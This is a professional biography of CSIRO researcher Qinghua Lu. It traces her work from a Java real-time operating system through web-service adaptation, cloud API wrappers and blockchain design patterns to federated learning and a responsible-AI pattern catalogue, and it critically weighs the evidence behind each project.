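# Qinghua Lu: a professional biography, from software architecture to responsible AI

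## Education and first research: operating systems, web services and the cloud

Qinghua Lu is a computer scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, where she works on software engineering and the safety of artificial intelligence. According to her CSIRO staff profile, *Dr Qinghua Lu*, she leads the agency's Software Systems Research Group and is the only member from Australia on the United Nations' 40-person scientific panel on AI. Before working on AI, she researched a very small operating system, then business software, then cloud computing. Much of this early research concerned how to keep a whole system working when part of it fails, stalls or changes.

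| Date | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Master's degree by research, computer science | University of Wollongong |
| By 2012 | Doctoral student and graduate researcher | University of New South Wales (UNSW) and NICTA, Sydney |
| 2013 | PhD | UNSW |
| By 2014 | Lecturer, with a continuing NICTA affiliation | China University of Petroleum, Qingdao |
| By 2023 | Principal research scientist, leader of the Responsible AI science team | Data61, CSIRO |
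| 2026 | Senior principal research scientist and group leader | CSIRO |

NICTA (National ICT Australia) was a research institute for information and communications technology. CSIRO later combined it with its own Digital Productivity team to form Data61, the agency's digital and AI research arm.

The *architecture* of a software system consists of its main parts, the connections between them, and the design decisions that are hard to change later. A bank's choice to keep every account in one central database is architectural, because reversing it would mean rewriting much of the software around it. A *quality attribute* is a measurable property of the whole system, such as availability, security or cost, and architects choose a structure to achieve it. Improving one quality attribute often worsens another. For example, a second copy of the bank's database improves availability but costs more.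 A *design pattern* is a reusable solution to a recurring design problem, documented with the context it suits, its benefits and its drawbacks. An example is keeping a standby copy and switching to it when the main one fails.

### An operating system in Java

Lu's research master's thesis at the University of Wollongong was *Real-time operating system in Java* (2007). (The November 2024 date in the university's repository is when it posted the file.) An operating system shares a computer's processor and memory among running programs, called processes. A real-time operating system must also meet deadlines, usually because it controls physical equipment. If a valve has to close within ten milliseconds, a correct command that arrives after twenty is a failure. Such systems have to run unattended for years.

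The thesis examined a question from the research literature, whether writing a real-time operating system in a "safe" programming language would prevent an errant process from crashing it. An errant process is one that misbehaves, typically because of a programming mistake. In a language such as C, a faulty program can write over memory that belongs to another program or to the operating system, and on a small chip without memory protection this may crash the whole system. Java prevents this in two stages. Its compiler rejects some unsafe operations before the program runs, and run-time checks catch errors such as reading past the end of a list, so that the program can handle them instead of continuing with corrupted data.

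Lu's test case was JARTOS, an operating system that she wrote mainly in Java for a microcontroller, or single-chip computer, called TINI. JARTOS relies on each process to do a short piece of work and then give up the processor so that the next can run. A process stuck in an endless loop would never give it up, so a timer interrupts the processor at regular intervals. At each interruption, JARTOS updates its clock and times out the current process if it has overrun.

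In a system with deadlines, each interruption takes time away from whatever was running. Lu therefore kept interruptions to a minimum and used polling for input and output where possible. With polling, the software initiates each check for new data instead of being interrupted by the device, though data can sit unread until the next check. Where an interruption was unavoidable, the code that handled it only set some flags and values, then returned at once to the interrupted process.

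The tests concerned timing. Missed deadlines can throw processes out of step, and the causes are often very hard to find, partly because measuring a system slows it down. Lu designed a set of performance measurements meant to give the right information while slowing the system as little as possible, and used them on both the TINI hardware and JARTOS.

The design supports at most a qualified answer to the crash question. Java's checks stop a process from corrupting memory, and the timeout handles a process that does not release the processor. But JARTOS was written mostly in Java, and Java's guarantees do not cover the code underneath it, including the virtual machine that executes Java programs. A process could also use up the available memory, or send the equipment a wrong command within its time limit. Even careful timing measurements are evidence only about deadlines, not about these other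 failures.

In *Developing real-time systems in Java on Macintosh* (September 2007), McKerrow, Lu and colleagues examined the tools available for such work and the promise of the Sun SPOT, a credit-card-sized wireless computer that ran Java. In *Design and performance of a minimal real-time operating system* (2012), Lu, McKerrow and Zhou built a minimal operating system on the Sun SPOT, ran its processes as threads (separate strands of activity within one program) and measured its performance. They motivated the work with the same question about errant processes as Lu's 2007 thesis, which had evidently not settled it.

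Lu also turned the thesis into a book in 2012, with the crash question as its subtitle. Her name is common, but the book's author note confirms that the Qinghua Lu who wrote JARTOS is the same person. She was by then a doctoral student at UNSW and a graduate researcher in NICTA's Software Systems Research Group, with interests in real-time operating systems and "business-driven IT management". The latter was the subject of her doctorate.

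### Choosing changes by business value

Lu completed her PhD at UNSW in 2013, working with Ross Jeffery and Vladimir Tosic. In her thesis, *Autonomic Business-Driven Decision-Making for Adaptation of Service-Oriented Systems*, she moved from work on a single chip to the software that runs a company's daily business. A *web service* is a program that other programs can call over a network, for example to check a credit card or book a courier. Companies chain several together into a *composition* that carries out a business process, such as fulfilling an order. Each run of the process, such as one customer's order, is an *instance*.

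A supplier may drop out, or a service may become slow or expensive, while many orders are half finished. There are usually several ways to adapt, such as switching to another supplier, waiting, skipping a step or cancelling. Most earlier researchers chose among them by optimising quality of service, meaning technical measures such as response time. Lu argued that the technically best choice might not be the one worth most to the business. She set out to build software that would decide automatically, separately for each instance and while the process was running, to maximise total business value within limits on cost, time and resources.

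Stated generically, the problem has this form. Let *i* stand for an affected instance and *j* for one of the ways to adapt it. Let *v*ᵢⱼ be the business value of that adaptation and *c*ᵢⱼ its cost, and let *x*ᵢⱼ equal 1 if the software selects it and 0 if not. The software then looks for the selection that

- maximises Σᵢ Σⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ, the total value over all instances,
- picks exactly one adaptation per instance, so that Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every *i*,
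- and keeps total cost within the budget *C*, so that Σᵢ Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *C*.

Limits on time and on shared resources are further conditions of the same kind. Because of the shared limits, the options must be chosen together. Without them, each instance could take its own best option.

In an invented example, two orders lose their supplier at the same moment. A fast replacement supplier can take only one order, while a slow one can take any number. Order A is worth 100 with the fast supplier and 80 with the slow one. Order B is worth 90 with the fast supplier and 30 with the slow one.

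| Order A | Order B | Total value | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 190 | No, only one fast slot |
| Fast | Slow | 130 | Yes |
| Slow | Fast | 170 | Yes |
| Slow | Slow | 110 | Yes |

Software that handles the orders one at a time, starting with A, gives A the fast slot because A is then worth 100 instead of 80. B gets the slow supplier, and the total is 130. Software that decides for both orders together gives the fast slot to B, because it adds 60 to B's value and only 20 to A's, and the total is 170. The one-at-a-time method would also have reached 170 if B had happened to come first. A method that considered only speed would rank the two results equally, since each has one fast order and one slow one.

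Anyone can check the combinations for two orders by hand, but ten instances with three options each have 59,049 combinations, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Lu therefore used *constraint programming*, in which the programmer states the goal and the limits, and a general-purpose solver does the search. The solver can discard large groups of bad combinations without trying each one.

She and Tosic had set out the main idea in an early conference paper from her doctoral years. Lu and Tosic, in *MiniMASC+MiniZinc* (2010), described a piece of middleware, meaning software that sits between applications and the services they call, which made a separate adaptation decision for each instance. They expressed the decision problem in MiniZinc, an existing language for constraint programming. The following year *Support for concurrent adaptation of multiple Web service compositions* (2011) extended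 the approach to several instances that need adapting at the same time, the situation of the two orders. There the work was divided among three components:

- a policy language, WS-Policy4MASC, in which people write down the possible adaptations and what each is worth to the business;
- a model in MiniZinc, which states the optimisation problem;
- the middleware, by now named MiniZnMASC, whose algorithms work out how to adapt each instance.

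A manager can then change the value of an on-time delivery by editing a policy, without changing the program. Two further papers from 2011, both in the bibliography on the page *Qinghua Lu*, connected the policy language to the Business Motivation Model, an industry standard for recording a company's goals and strategies. The aim was to enable the software to evaluate an adaptation against the company's goals, which are not always financial.

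In the thesis, Lu evaluated the whole approach with a prototype, case studies and experiments. She found that the algorithms worked correctly and scaled, and that making adaptation decisions for several instances together can lead to better business results than making them one at a time. The joint method has an advantage only when instances compete for a scarce resource. If the fast supplier in the example had two free slots, both methods would reach 190.

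A second limit is that somebody has to estimate the values in the policies, and the solver maximises whatever values it is given. Suppose, in the invented example, that the slow delivery of order B was actually worth 75, not 30. The best plan would then be to give the fast slot to A after all, for a total of 175, but the software, still using 30, would choose the worse plan. Experiments on correctness and scalability cannot detect this kind of error. To find it, a company would have to compare its estimates with what the orders turned out to be worth.

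Lu held that the solutions could apply to other kinds of software, and that the policy language and the middleware were only examples. The formulation supports this, since it needs a set of affected items, some options for each, a value for each option and a few shared limits, none of which is specific to web services. Her later papers include one from 2013 on choosing how to deploy applications in the cloud when their availability is uncertain, and one from 2017 on automatic deployment decisions for large-scale data analysis.

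### NICTA, Qingdao and slow operations in the cloud

After her doctorate, Lu took a teaching post in China. The author note in the 2014 book version of her thesis describes her as a lecturer at the College of Computer and Communication Engineering of China University of Petroleum. She kept her tie to NICTA and listed both affiliations on a paper that year with colleagues from the two institutions. The NICTA authors included Len Bass, Liming Zhu and Xiwei Xu, who all later wrote with her on AI.

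*Mechanisms and Architectures for Tail-Tolerant System Operations in Cloud* (2014), which Lu, Zhu and colleagues wrote for the cloud computing workshop HotCloud, is about the maintenance work that keeps an application running, such as installing it, upgrading it and changing its configuration. In the cloud, engineers do this work by sending the provider requests such as "start a new machine" or "attach this disk". They send them through an *application programming interface*, or API, a set of commands that one program can send to another. Because the provider's side is not fully reliable, a request can hang, come back late, fail with an unclear error message, or appear to succeed and fail afterwards.

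Most such operations finish quickly, but a few, which engineers call the *long tail*, take much longer. These few matter because one big operation is made up of many small requests and is not finished until the slowest of them is. Suppose, for illustration, that an upgrade needs fifty new machines and that each request has a 2% chance of being very slow, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the fifty is slow is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Engineers can reduce the delay by eliminating the very slow requests or by arranging the operation so that it does not have to wait for them, while improving the average time would not help much.

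Lu and colleagues worked at two levels. At the lower level, they wrapped the provider's API calls in their own code. When asked to start a machine, such a wrapper can set its own time limit and try again, or send a second request and keep whichever machine arrives first. Under the same illustrative assumption, two independent requests are both slow only 0.04% of the time, and the chance of a delay somewhere among fifty machines falls from 64% to about 2%. The second request leaves a surplus machine that someone has to shut down and may have to pay for. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because when a whole data centre is struggling, the second request will probably be slow too.

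At the upper level they used deployment tactics, which are ways of arranging the application's machines so that the operation tolerates delays. For instance, an operator might keep a few spare machines running so that the upgrade does not have to wait for new ones. This is architecture in the sense defined earlier, because the engineers arrange the parts they control to make the whole system more dependable than the provider's service it runs on, without changing that service.

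In the initial evaluation, the mechanisms and tactics together reduced the long tail effectively. A few months later, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2015) made a fuller case for the lower level in *A Tail-Tolerant Cloud API Wrapper*, published in the magazine *IEEE Software*. To see whether the problem affected users outside the laboratory, they searched the discussion forum for Amazon's EC2, a service that rents out computers by the hour, and found that 45% of complaints referred to timing failures in the API. They then measured how long API calls take, which confirmed the long tail, and compared wrapped calls with unwrapped ones, which showed that the wrapper largely removed it.

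The comparison is the strongest part of this evidence because it shows results with and without the remedy. The forum figure is a share of complaints, and people do not post about requests that went well, so it shows that timing was a prominent grievance among customers with a problem but does not estimate how often requests stall. The forum search and the experiments both used a single provider, as it was in the mid-2010s. Another provider's API might have a shorter tail of delays, or a tail with different causes, so the same time limit might not suit it. An engineer would have to measure that provider's delays before using the wrapper there.

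## Blockchain research and the move to Data61

After her work on the cloud, Lu turned to blockchain, a record shared across many computers that can be added to but not secretly altered. As in her cloud work, she could not change the component's inconvenient properties, so she designed the software around it to compensate.

During this period she also moved from Qingdao to Data61, at some point between 2014, when she was still a lecturer at China University of Petroleum, and July 2019, when *uBaaS* (Lu, Xu et al., 2019) listed Data61 as her affiliation. CSIRO's profile of her gives neither a start date nor a first job title. Lu told Donnellan (2022) in a CSIRO interview that the chance to do science with a real impact had attracted her. She kept working with people in Qingdao. One of them, Yue Liu, later became a doctoral student at UNSW under Lu, Liming Zhu and Hye-Young Paik, according to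 CSIRO's *JUNE*.

Zhu and Xiwei Xu, both co-authors from the NICTA years, were her closest colleagues in this work. Zhu joined NICTA in 2006 and became research director of Data61's Software and Computational Systems programme in 2015. The programme gave Lu its Women in Science award in 2020. Zhu chaired Standards Australia's blockchain committee from 2016 to 2024. CSIRO's *Dr Liming Zhu* now describes him as a research director at CSIRO and former head of Data61.

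Xu, who also uses the name Sherry, was a senior research scientist in Data61's Architecture and Analytics Platforms team in 2021. CSIRO's *Xiwei Xu* now lists her as a principal research scientist. She and Zhu had started working on blockchain before Lu's first paper on it. Their 2016 paper with other colleagues, "The Blockchain as a Software Connector", won a most influential paper award ten years later. Xu was the first author of the joint papers on design patterns and product tracing, and Lu was the first author of the one on uBaaS. Zhu co-authored all three. Xu told Donnellan (2021), in *CSIRO's Data61 researcher named one of the most impactful in the world*, that she and Lu used problems from industry projects to drive their research.

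### Why blockchain is an architectural problem

A blockchain groups its entries, called transactions, into blocks and links each block to the one before. Every participating computer, or *node*, holds a copy, so changing an old entry requires changing all the later blocks on all the nodes. Developers can also put programs, called *smart contracts*, on the chain for the nodes to run.

This structure protects the data against tampering and keeps them available when a node fails. Lu and colleagues set out what it costs the architect:

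- **Storage.** The chain contains the full history of all transactions, so it only grows. The size of a block also limits how much data one transaction can carry.
- **Privacy.** Every participant can read everything on the chain, even when a single organisation runs it.
- **Change.** Developers cannot simply correct a smart contract after installing it. By default any participant can also call any of its functions, and one unprotected function in a library for digital wallets led to the freezing of about 500,000 units of the currency ether.

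The architect also has to choose who may run the nodes. Anyone can join a public blockchain, which gives the most transparency but performs worst and costs most. A single organisation runs a private blockchain, which is the cheapest and most flexible type. A consortium blockchain, with nodes at several approved organisations, falls between the two.

One design pattern, *hash integrity*, deals with the storage problem. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, its hash, from which nobody can reconstruct the file. Suppose a laboratory's report on a shipment is a 20-megabyte file and the blockchain has 100 nodes. Storing the file on the chain would take 2 gigabytes across the network. With the pattern, the laboratory keeps the file in an ordinary database and records only its 32-byte hash on the chain, which takes 3,200 bytes across the network. A buyer who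 receives the report computes its hash and compares it with the recorded one. If anyone has changed even one figure in the report, the hashes differ.

The comparison detects changes made after the laboratory recorded the hash. It cannot show that the report was true, and the laboratory cannot recover a lost file from its hash. A hash also does not reliably hide very short or predictable content. If a file can contain only "pass" or "fail", an outsider can compute both hashes and see which one matches.

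### Tracing imported products

Lu and Xu first applied these ideas to originChain, a system for tracing where products come from. The records pass between companies that do not fully trust one another, and regulations change. In *Adaptable Blockchain-Based Systems* (2017), Lu and Xu therefore wanted a record that all parties could trust and that could adapt to those changes.

In the uBaaS paper, Lu and colleagues describe a process for goods imported into China that involves many parties. A supplier applies to a tracing agency, which checks the paperwork and sends an inspector to the factory. A second inspector examines the goods at the freight yard, watches the loading and seals the containers, while a laboratory tests a sample. If everything is in order, the agency issues a certificate. When all these parties rely on one central database, they have to trust whoever runs it.

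In *Designing blockchain-based applications a case study for imported product traceability* (2019), Xu, Lu and colleagues replaced the central database of an existing tracing system with a blockchain. Smart contracts automatically checked whether products complied with the regulations. After analysing the architecture qualitatively and quantitatively, the team concluded that the structure of the smart contracts had a large effect on the quality of the whole system. For example, if one contract held both the product records and the rule for judging them, developers would have to install a new contract and move all the records to it whenever the rule changed. If the rule had its own contract, they could replace that one and leave the records alone.

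*SugarChain* (2023), a later study of tracing in Indian sugarcane farming, reports that originChain ran on a private blockchain across the tracing company's offices in three countries, and that the company planned to form a consortium with laboratories, large suppliers and retailers. Until then, the company controlled every copy of the record, so outsiders had to trust it not to change them all.

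Len Bass, another of Lu's co-authors from the NICTA years, wrote the foreword to *Architecture for Blockchain Applications* (2019), a book by Xu, Weber and Staples to which Lu contributed. In it he raised a broader doubt, writing that he saw no inherent reason why existing distributed databases could not add cryptography and unalterable records. On this view, the hard part is getting institutions to cooperate, with or without a blockchain. The objection is strongest for a system that one company runs, and weaker when organisations with opposing interests hold their own copies.

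### Patterns as ready-made services

In 2018 Xu, Pautasso, Zhu, Lu and Weber presented a collection of patterns for blockchain applications at a conference on design patterns in Germany, as CSIRO's *Architecture and Analytics Platforms* records. The 2019 book has a catalogue of 15 patterns, and an extended collection followed in 2025. Lu also gave a workshop keynote on pattern-driven blockchain design in 2021. But a pattern is only a description, and a developer still has to turn it into working code. Lu and colleagues built uBaaS (short for "unified blockchain as a service") to do that part for the developer. It offers six patterns as services:

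| Pattern | Problem | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| On-chain and off-chain | Some data are too large or too private for the chain | Puts only selected fields on the chain and keeps the data in a database |
| Hash integrity | A file is too large for the chain | Records the file's hash |
| Data encryption | All participants can read the chain | Encrypts data before recording them |
| Multiple authorities | Some approvers may be unavailable | Accepts a set number of approvals from a longer list |
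| Dynamic binding | Nobody knows in advance who will approve | Accepts whoever presents a secret |
| Embedded permission | Anyone can call any function | Checks the caller's address first |

For the last three, the developer submits a smart contract and selects a function, and uBaaS adds the protective code. The team's test case was the tracing process for imports, in which one function marked a product sample as having passed. With the multiple authorities service, that function would run only after enough laboratories had agreed. Another service sets up the blockchain itself on computers the developer chooses, so the developer does not depend on one cloud company.

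The dynamic binding example shows that a developer still has to understand the patterns. The team used dynamic binding to restrict who could look up a service agreement, with a function that required a secret before returning the text. However, every participant can read the chain directly without going through the function, so a confidential agreement also needs encryption.

The team tested uBaaS on rented cloud machines, using up to 100 as blockchain nodes. Blockchain setup time rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes, and the time to write a record rose in proportion to the number of fields. Creating a data registry on the chain took much longer than creating a database table, because the nodes first had to produce a new block. Still, 96.7% of the registries were ready within 50 seconds. Reading was much faster than writing, since each node reads from its own copy.

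These results show that the services work and do not slow down disproportionately as the system grows. But the main argument for uBaaS was that it would make developers more productive and their applications better. To test that, the team would have had to ask developers to build the same application with and without uBaaS, then compare the time they took and the mistakes they made.

### Digital identity and hydrogen

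Lu next applied the approach to digital identity. *Design Patterns for Blockchain-based Self-Sovereign Identity* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) collected 12 patterns for systems in which people hold their own credentials. In such a system, a graduate can show an employer a degree certificate without going back to the university. Three patterns concern cryptographic keys, five concern identifiers and four concern the credentials.

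In one of these patterns, a person has a master key that controls several sub-keys, one for each identity, such as student or company intern. Because the person signs with a different key for each identity, an observer of the chain cannot easily link the identities. The person can use the master key to revoke and replace a lost sub-key, but losing the master key means losing control of every identity. Liu and colleagues listed each pattern's benefits and drawbacks, along with existing products that use it. The products are evidence that developers found a pattern practical, but not that it works better than the alternatives. In *Design-Pattern-as-a-Service for Blockchain-based Self-Sovereign Identity*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020) followed up by turning the patterns into ready-made services, as uBaaS had done, and testing a prototype.

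In the 2022 interview, Lu said she was proudest of CSIRO's hydrogen accreditation project. She led the project and oversaw the digital side of the hydrogen supply chain. Hydrogen made with renewable power is chemically the same as hydrogen made from fossil fuels, so, as JD Supra's *Global Interest in Clean Energy* explains, testing the gas cannot show how it was made. A buyer who wants low-emission hydrogen therefore has to rely on records. In 2021, Xu described the project's result as a blockchain-based certification system that applied methods from the team's supply-chain research. As with the laboratory report, a blockchain can preserve a producer's figures, but someone still has to check them at the plant.

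### Federated learning

The same methods led Lu to AI through *federated learning*, a way to train one model on data that several organisations cannot pool. Lo, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Blockchain-based Trustworthy Federated Learning Architecture*, a team that included Lu, Xu and Zhu, used it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. A central server sends the current model to each hospital.
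2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own X-rays and returns the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
3. The server averages the parameters to make a new shared model.

The X-rays never leave the hospitals, so nobody else can check whether a hospital used genuine images or tell whose contribution made the shared model worse. To make the hospitals accountable, the team gave each hospital and the server a blockchain node. A smart contract records a hash of every model a hospital trains, a "data version" for the images it used, and a hash of each new shared model. The team first tried to store whole models on the chain but found them too large, so it used the off-chain pattern from the 2018 collection instead. If the shared model performs badly, an auditor can trace which hospital supplied which part of it.

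The record is less reliable for the training data, because the data version is a hash of only a timestamp and the size of the data. A hospital could substitute other images of the same total size and the record would still match. In a 2020 paper on equipment failures, Weishan Zhang, Lu and colleagues had recorded the clients' data in a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many items into one so that a substitution can be detected. The 2021 tests measured only the blockchain's speed, not whether it could help catch a hospital that supplied bad data. Uploads took between 2.3 and 5.9 seconds on average, depending on how the three hospitals took turns, and retrieval took about 4 milliseconds.

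"Fairness" in this paper means balance between diagnoses, not between groups of patients. Normal X-rays are the most common, so a model can do well by favouring that answer. The team's remedy was to choose rare diagnoses more often during training. If *s*ₖ is the number of test images with diagnosis *k*, each training image with that diagnosis gets the weight

*w*ₖ = (Σⱼ *s*ⱼ) / *s*ₖ

The test set had 5,305 images, including 2,541 normal images and 324 showing pneumonia, so the weights were about 2.1 and 16.4. In the first hospital's data, 48% of the images were normal and 6% showed pneumonia. If the chance of selection is proportional to the weight, each of these two groups makes up about a quarter of the images the model trains on.

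The team randomly divided 21,220 public X-rays among three simulated hospitals and a test set. It trained two standard image-recognition models, ResNet50 and GhostNet, three times each with and without the weights.

| Run | Model | Test accuracy without weights | Test accuracy with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet50 | 82.34% | 82.53% |
| 1 | GhostNet | 82.39% | 82.92% |
| 2 | ResNet50 | 81.55% | 79.26% |
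| 2 | GhostNet | 81.49% | 84.90% |
| 3 | ResNet50 | 64.28% | 75.76% |
| 3 | GhostNet | 85.22% | 85.30% |

Accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons, but three of the gains were about half a percentage point or less. The largest gain came in the third run, where ResNet50 without weights scored 18 points lower than in the first. Three runs that vary this much are too few to distinguish a small improvement from chance. The random division also gave all three hospitals nearly the same mix of diagnoses, but the team had set out to help hospitals with different mixes.

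A second test addressed fairness more directly. The team compared the most accurate models with and without weights on 3,600 X-rays, 900 for each of the four diagnoses. The model without weights tended to predict "normal", while the one with weights identified more of the COVID-19 cases. This is the better evidence for the method, but the pneumonia images may have overlapped with the training data. The original test set had only 324 of them, so if the 900 came from the same collection, at least 576 had been available for training.

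The team published a journal version in 2023, which UNSW's *Select Publications* lists under a title beginning "Toward Trustworthy AI". By 2025, other researchers had developed enough such designs that *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) treated them as a distinct class of systems.

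## Responsible AI at Data61: turning principles into engineering practice

Lu had tried to make one kind of AI system accountable in her federated learning work. Her next project was *responsible AI* in general, the practice of building and running AI systems so that they meet stated ethical and legal principles. In March 2022 she told Donnellan that many ethical principles and guidelines had appeared, but that they were often too high-level to apply across industry and organisations had not put them into practice.

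Data61 and the federal industry department developed Australia's eight AI ethics principles, first published in 2019, according to the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). The principles cover wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, contestability (people can challenge a decision) and accountability. The fairness principle rules out unfair discrimination, but a developer building software to screen loan applications still has to decide which groups of applicants to compare, how large a difference in approval rates is acceptable, and who will check again after a year of use.

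Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) also argued, in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, that most AI researchers were looking for solutions in algorithms, while the problems arose in every component of a system and at every stage of its development. For example, a bank could have a statistically fair lending model and still give rejected applicants no way to appeal. The team proposed to work on governance, the development process, and the design of the product. The paper won a distinguished paper award from SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

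At the time of the 2022 interview, Lu led Data61's Software Engineering for AI team and was science lead of its Responsible AI research team. By 2023, according to the biography *Qinghua Lu*, she was a principal research scientist and led the Responsible AI science team. She won the Asia-Pacific Women in AI Trailblazer Award that year.

Liming Zhu and Xiwei Xu continued to work with her, and two senior colleagues joined them. One was Jon Whittle, the director of Data61 and a former dean of information technology at Monash University. InformIT's *Jon Whittle*, an author page for the team's 2023 book, lists about 850 staff and affiliates at Data61 and more than 200 partners in industry and government. Whittle therefore connected the research to the kinds of organisation it was meant for, and he co-wrote most of the papers described below.

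Didar Zowghi, a professor at CSIRO, co-wrote the pattern catalogue. She specialises in diversity and inclusion, and she and da Rimini published guidelines on diversity and inclusion in AI in 2023. She was still at CSIRO in July 2026, when she and Muneera Bano were finalists for a Eureka Prize, an Australian science award. CSIRO's *Solutions-led science recognised among 2026 Eureka Prize finalists* (2026) credits them with treating diversity and inclusion in AI as an engineering problem, much as Lu did with ethics more broadly.

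### What practitioners said was missing

The team began by asking people who build AI systems what they did about ethics. For *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers between February and April 2021, and presented the results at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2022. All 21 worked at one national science agency, almost certainly CSIRO. Ten worked in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five in land and water.

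The team recruited participants by email and through recommendations from earlier interviewees, and gave each a summary of the eight principles beforehand. Three interviewers, with backgrounds in machine learning, software engineering and AI ethics, asked participants which ethical issues had come up in their projects and how they had dealt with them. The median interview lasted about 37 minutes. The team stopped interviewing when it no longer produced new findings, then sorted the answers under the eight principles.

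Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17. Contestability came up in eight and human-centred values in only three. The more useful results concern what people did, or did not do, about the principles:

- They usually assessed risk once, at a single step. One interviewee described a long and careful privacy assessment, but a system that keeps learning from new data can develop problems after its assessment.
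- They left ethical requirements out or stated them as broad aims. One project was meant to benefit the environment by forecasting grass yields, but the benefit served as a motive, not as something to verify.
- When two principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other, without asking the people affected to weigh the choice.
- They wanted to keep checking systems after release, but existing operating practices offered little guidance.
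- Most kept track of versions of their code. They lacked tools that would use such records, for data and models as well as code, to deal with ethical concerns.

One interviewee argued that explanations are needed only until a system has been shown to work most of the time.

Lu and colleagues acknowledged that interviewing people from a single organisation was a limitation, but believed that their findings applied to most AI development teams. The sample gives reason for more caution, because twelve of the 21 interviewees were team or group leaders, and most of the 21 worked on research projects and concentrated on models. A bank has customers, regulators and a legal department, so its developers may neglect different things. The counts also show only what interviewees chose to discuss after reading a list of principles. The study is therefore better evidence of how project teams fail to act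 on good intentions than of how often this happens.

### Compiling the pattern catalogue

The interview paper ended with a first list of design patterns, like those from the blockchain work. The team then expanded the list into the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), compiled from a *multivocal literature review*, which covers "grey" literature, such as company and government web pages, as well as academic papers.

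They searched for material available up to 31 July 2022, combining terms for AI, for responsibility and for solutions. They excluded work that discussed only high-level principles or only algorithms, which left 205 academic items and 69 items of grey literature. They grouped the grey literature by organisation, so 13 tools from Microsoft counted as one item. They then looked for reusable solutions. For example, several papers used federated learning to protect private data, so "federated learner" became a pattern.

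The catalogue has three groups of patterns. Governance patterns are for regulators, managers and teams, and include ethics committees and independent oversight. Process patterns follow the stages of development from requirements to operation. Product patterns are parts an architect can build into the system.

The number of patterns varies by paper. The September 2023 author version of the catalogue paper, which appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys*, describes 55. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services*, an article from earlier that year (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), gives a total of 63.

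| Group | Stated in the chatbot article | Named in its list | Described in the catalogue paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Process | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Product | 22 | 21 | 14 |
| Total | 63 | 62 | 55 |

The chatbot article is therefore one pattern short of its stated total. The other seven patterns missing from the catalogue paper all concern how to train, correct or explain a model. They include a fairness assessor, a generator of random noise to protect data, and two tools for explaining a model's output. The team may have left them out because the review was about whole systems, not algorithms. The paper is in any case a summary, and refers readers to the fuller entries on CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* website.

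The entries describe drawbacks more openly than a typical list of best practices. An ethics committee may not have the expertise to judge a particular case. Consumers may not believe that a product with a trust mark is better than one without. A code of ethics relies on individuals to do the right thing, with little monitoring.

### An example: the ethical black box

One product pattern adapts the flight recorder for AI systems. After an accident or a near miss, investigators need to find out why the system acted as it did, and ordinary records may not show this. If a self-driving car hits a barrier, for example, the camera may have missed the barrier, the software may have detected it and chosen the wrong path, or the driver may have taken the wheel a second earlier. The damage could look the same in all three cases, though a different party would be responsible in each.

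The solution is a component that continuously records what the sensors detect, the system's internal state, its decisions, the actions of both system and operator, and their effects, with a time and location for each entry. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proposed keeping these records in an unalterable log so that nobody can rewrite them after an accident. A blockchain is one way to build such a log.

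They listed accountability and traceability as benefits and the loss of privacy as the drawback. A recorder in a car also records where its owner goes. An unalterable log makes this worse, because the owner cannot have an entry deleted. The hash integrity pattern from the blockchain work would reduce the problem by keeping the recordings outside the log, where the manufacturer could delete them.

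The architect also has to decide what to record, which is hard for principles like respect for human values that, unlike a car's speed, nobody knows how to measure. And a record of a model's inputs and outputs does not explain its decision. To investigate further, engineers would want to rerun the same model on the same inputs, so they would need to know exactly which version was in the car. Another pattern, the *co-versioning registry*, tracks which data, code and settings produced each version of a model. If several cars are involved, a *global-view auditor* compares their records to find contradictions.

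The catalogue paper cites RoboTIPS, a project to develop an ethical black box for social robots, as a known use. As with the digital identity patterns, such an example shows interest in the idea but doesn't show that it works.

### How well has the team tested the catalogue?

The review behind the catalogue shows that somebody proposed or used each solution, and many of the examples come from companies describing their own products. In the 2022 preprint, Lu and colleagues planned to test the catalogue's usefulness and effectiveness in industrial projects, and this was still the plan in the September 2023 version.

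The chatbot article was the closest the team came to such a test at the time. Its authors included Yuxiu Luo of the bank Westpac and Mingjian Tang of the software company Atlassian. They went through the development of a financial chatbot on a commercial platform, IBM Watson Assistant, listed what could go wrong at each stage, and chose patterns to deal with each problem. The table gives a selection.

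| Stage | Possible problem | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The chatbot's name or tone offends some customers | Assess the risk and collect ethical requirements from users |
| Design | The experts who write the answers have similar backgrounds | Form a more diverse team |
| Implementation | The platform's machine learning suggests a bad setting | Have a developer approve each suggestion |
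| Testing | The test cases themselves contain bias | Assess the test cases too |
| Deployment | A fault affects many customers at once | Release to a small group first |
| Monitoring | The chatbot gives unethical replies | Record conversations for independent review |

One of the team's examples shows how a pattern can make a principle specific enough to test. An Indigenous customer wants a chatbot to reply in both English and an Indigenous language. The team turned this into a requirement that every response come with language options, including an Indigenous one. A tester can check whether the chatbot meets that requirement, but could not check an instruction to "be inclusive". This addresses the interviewees' complaint that ethical requirements were too vague to verify.

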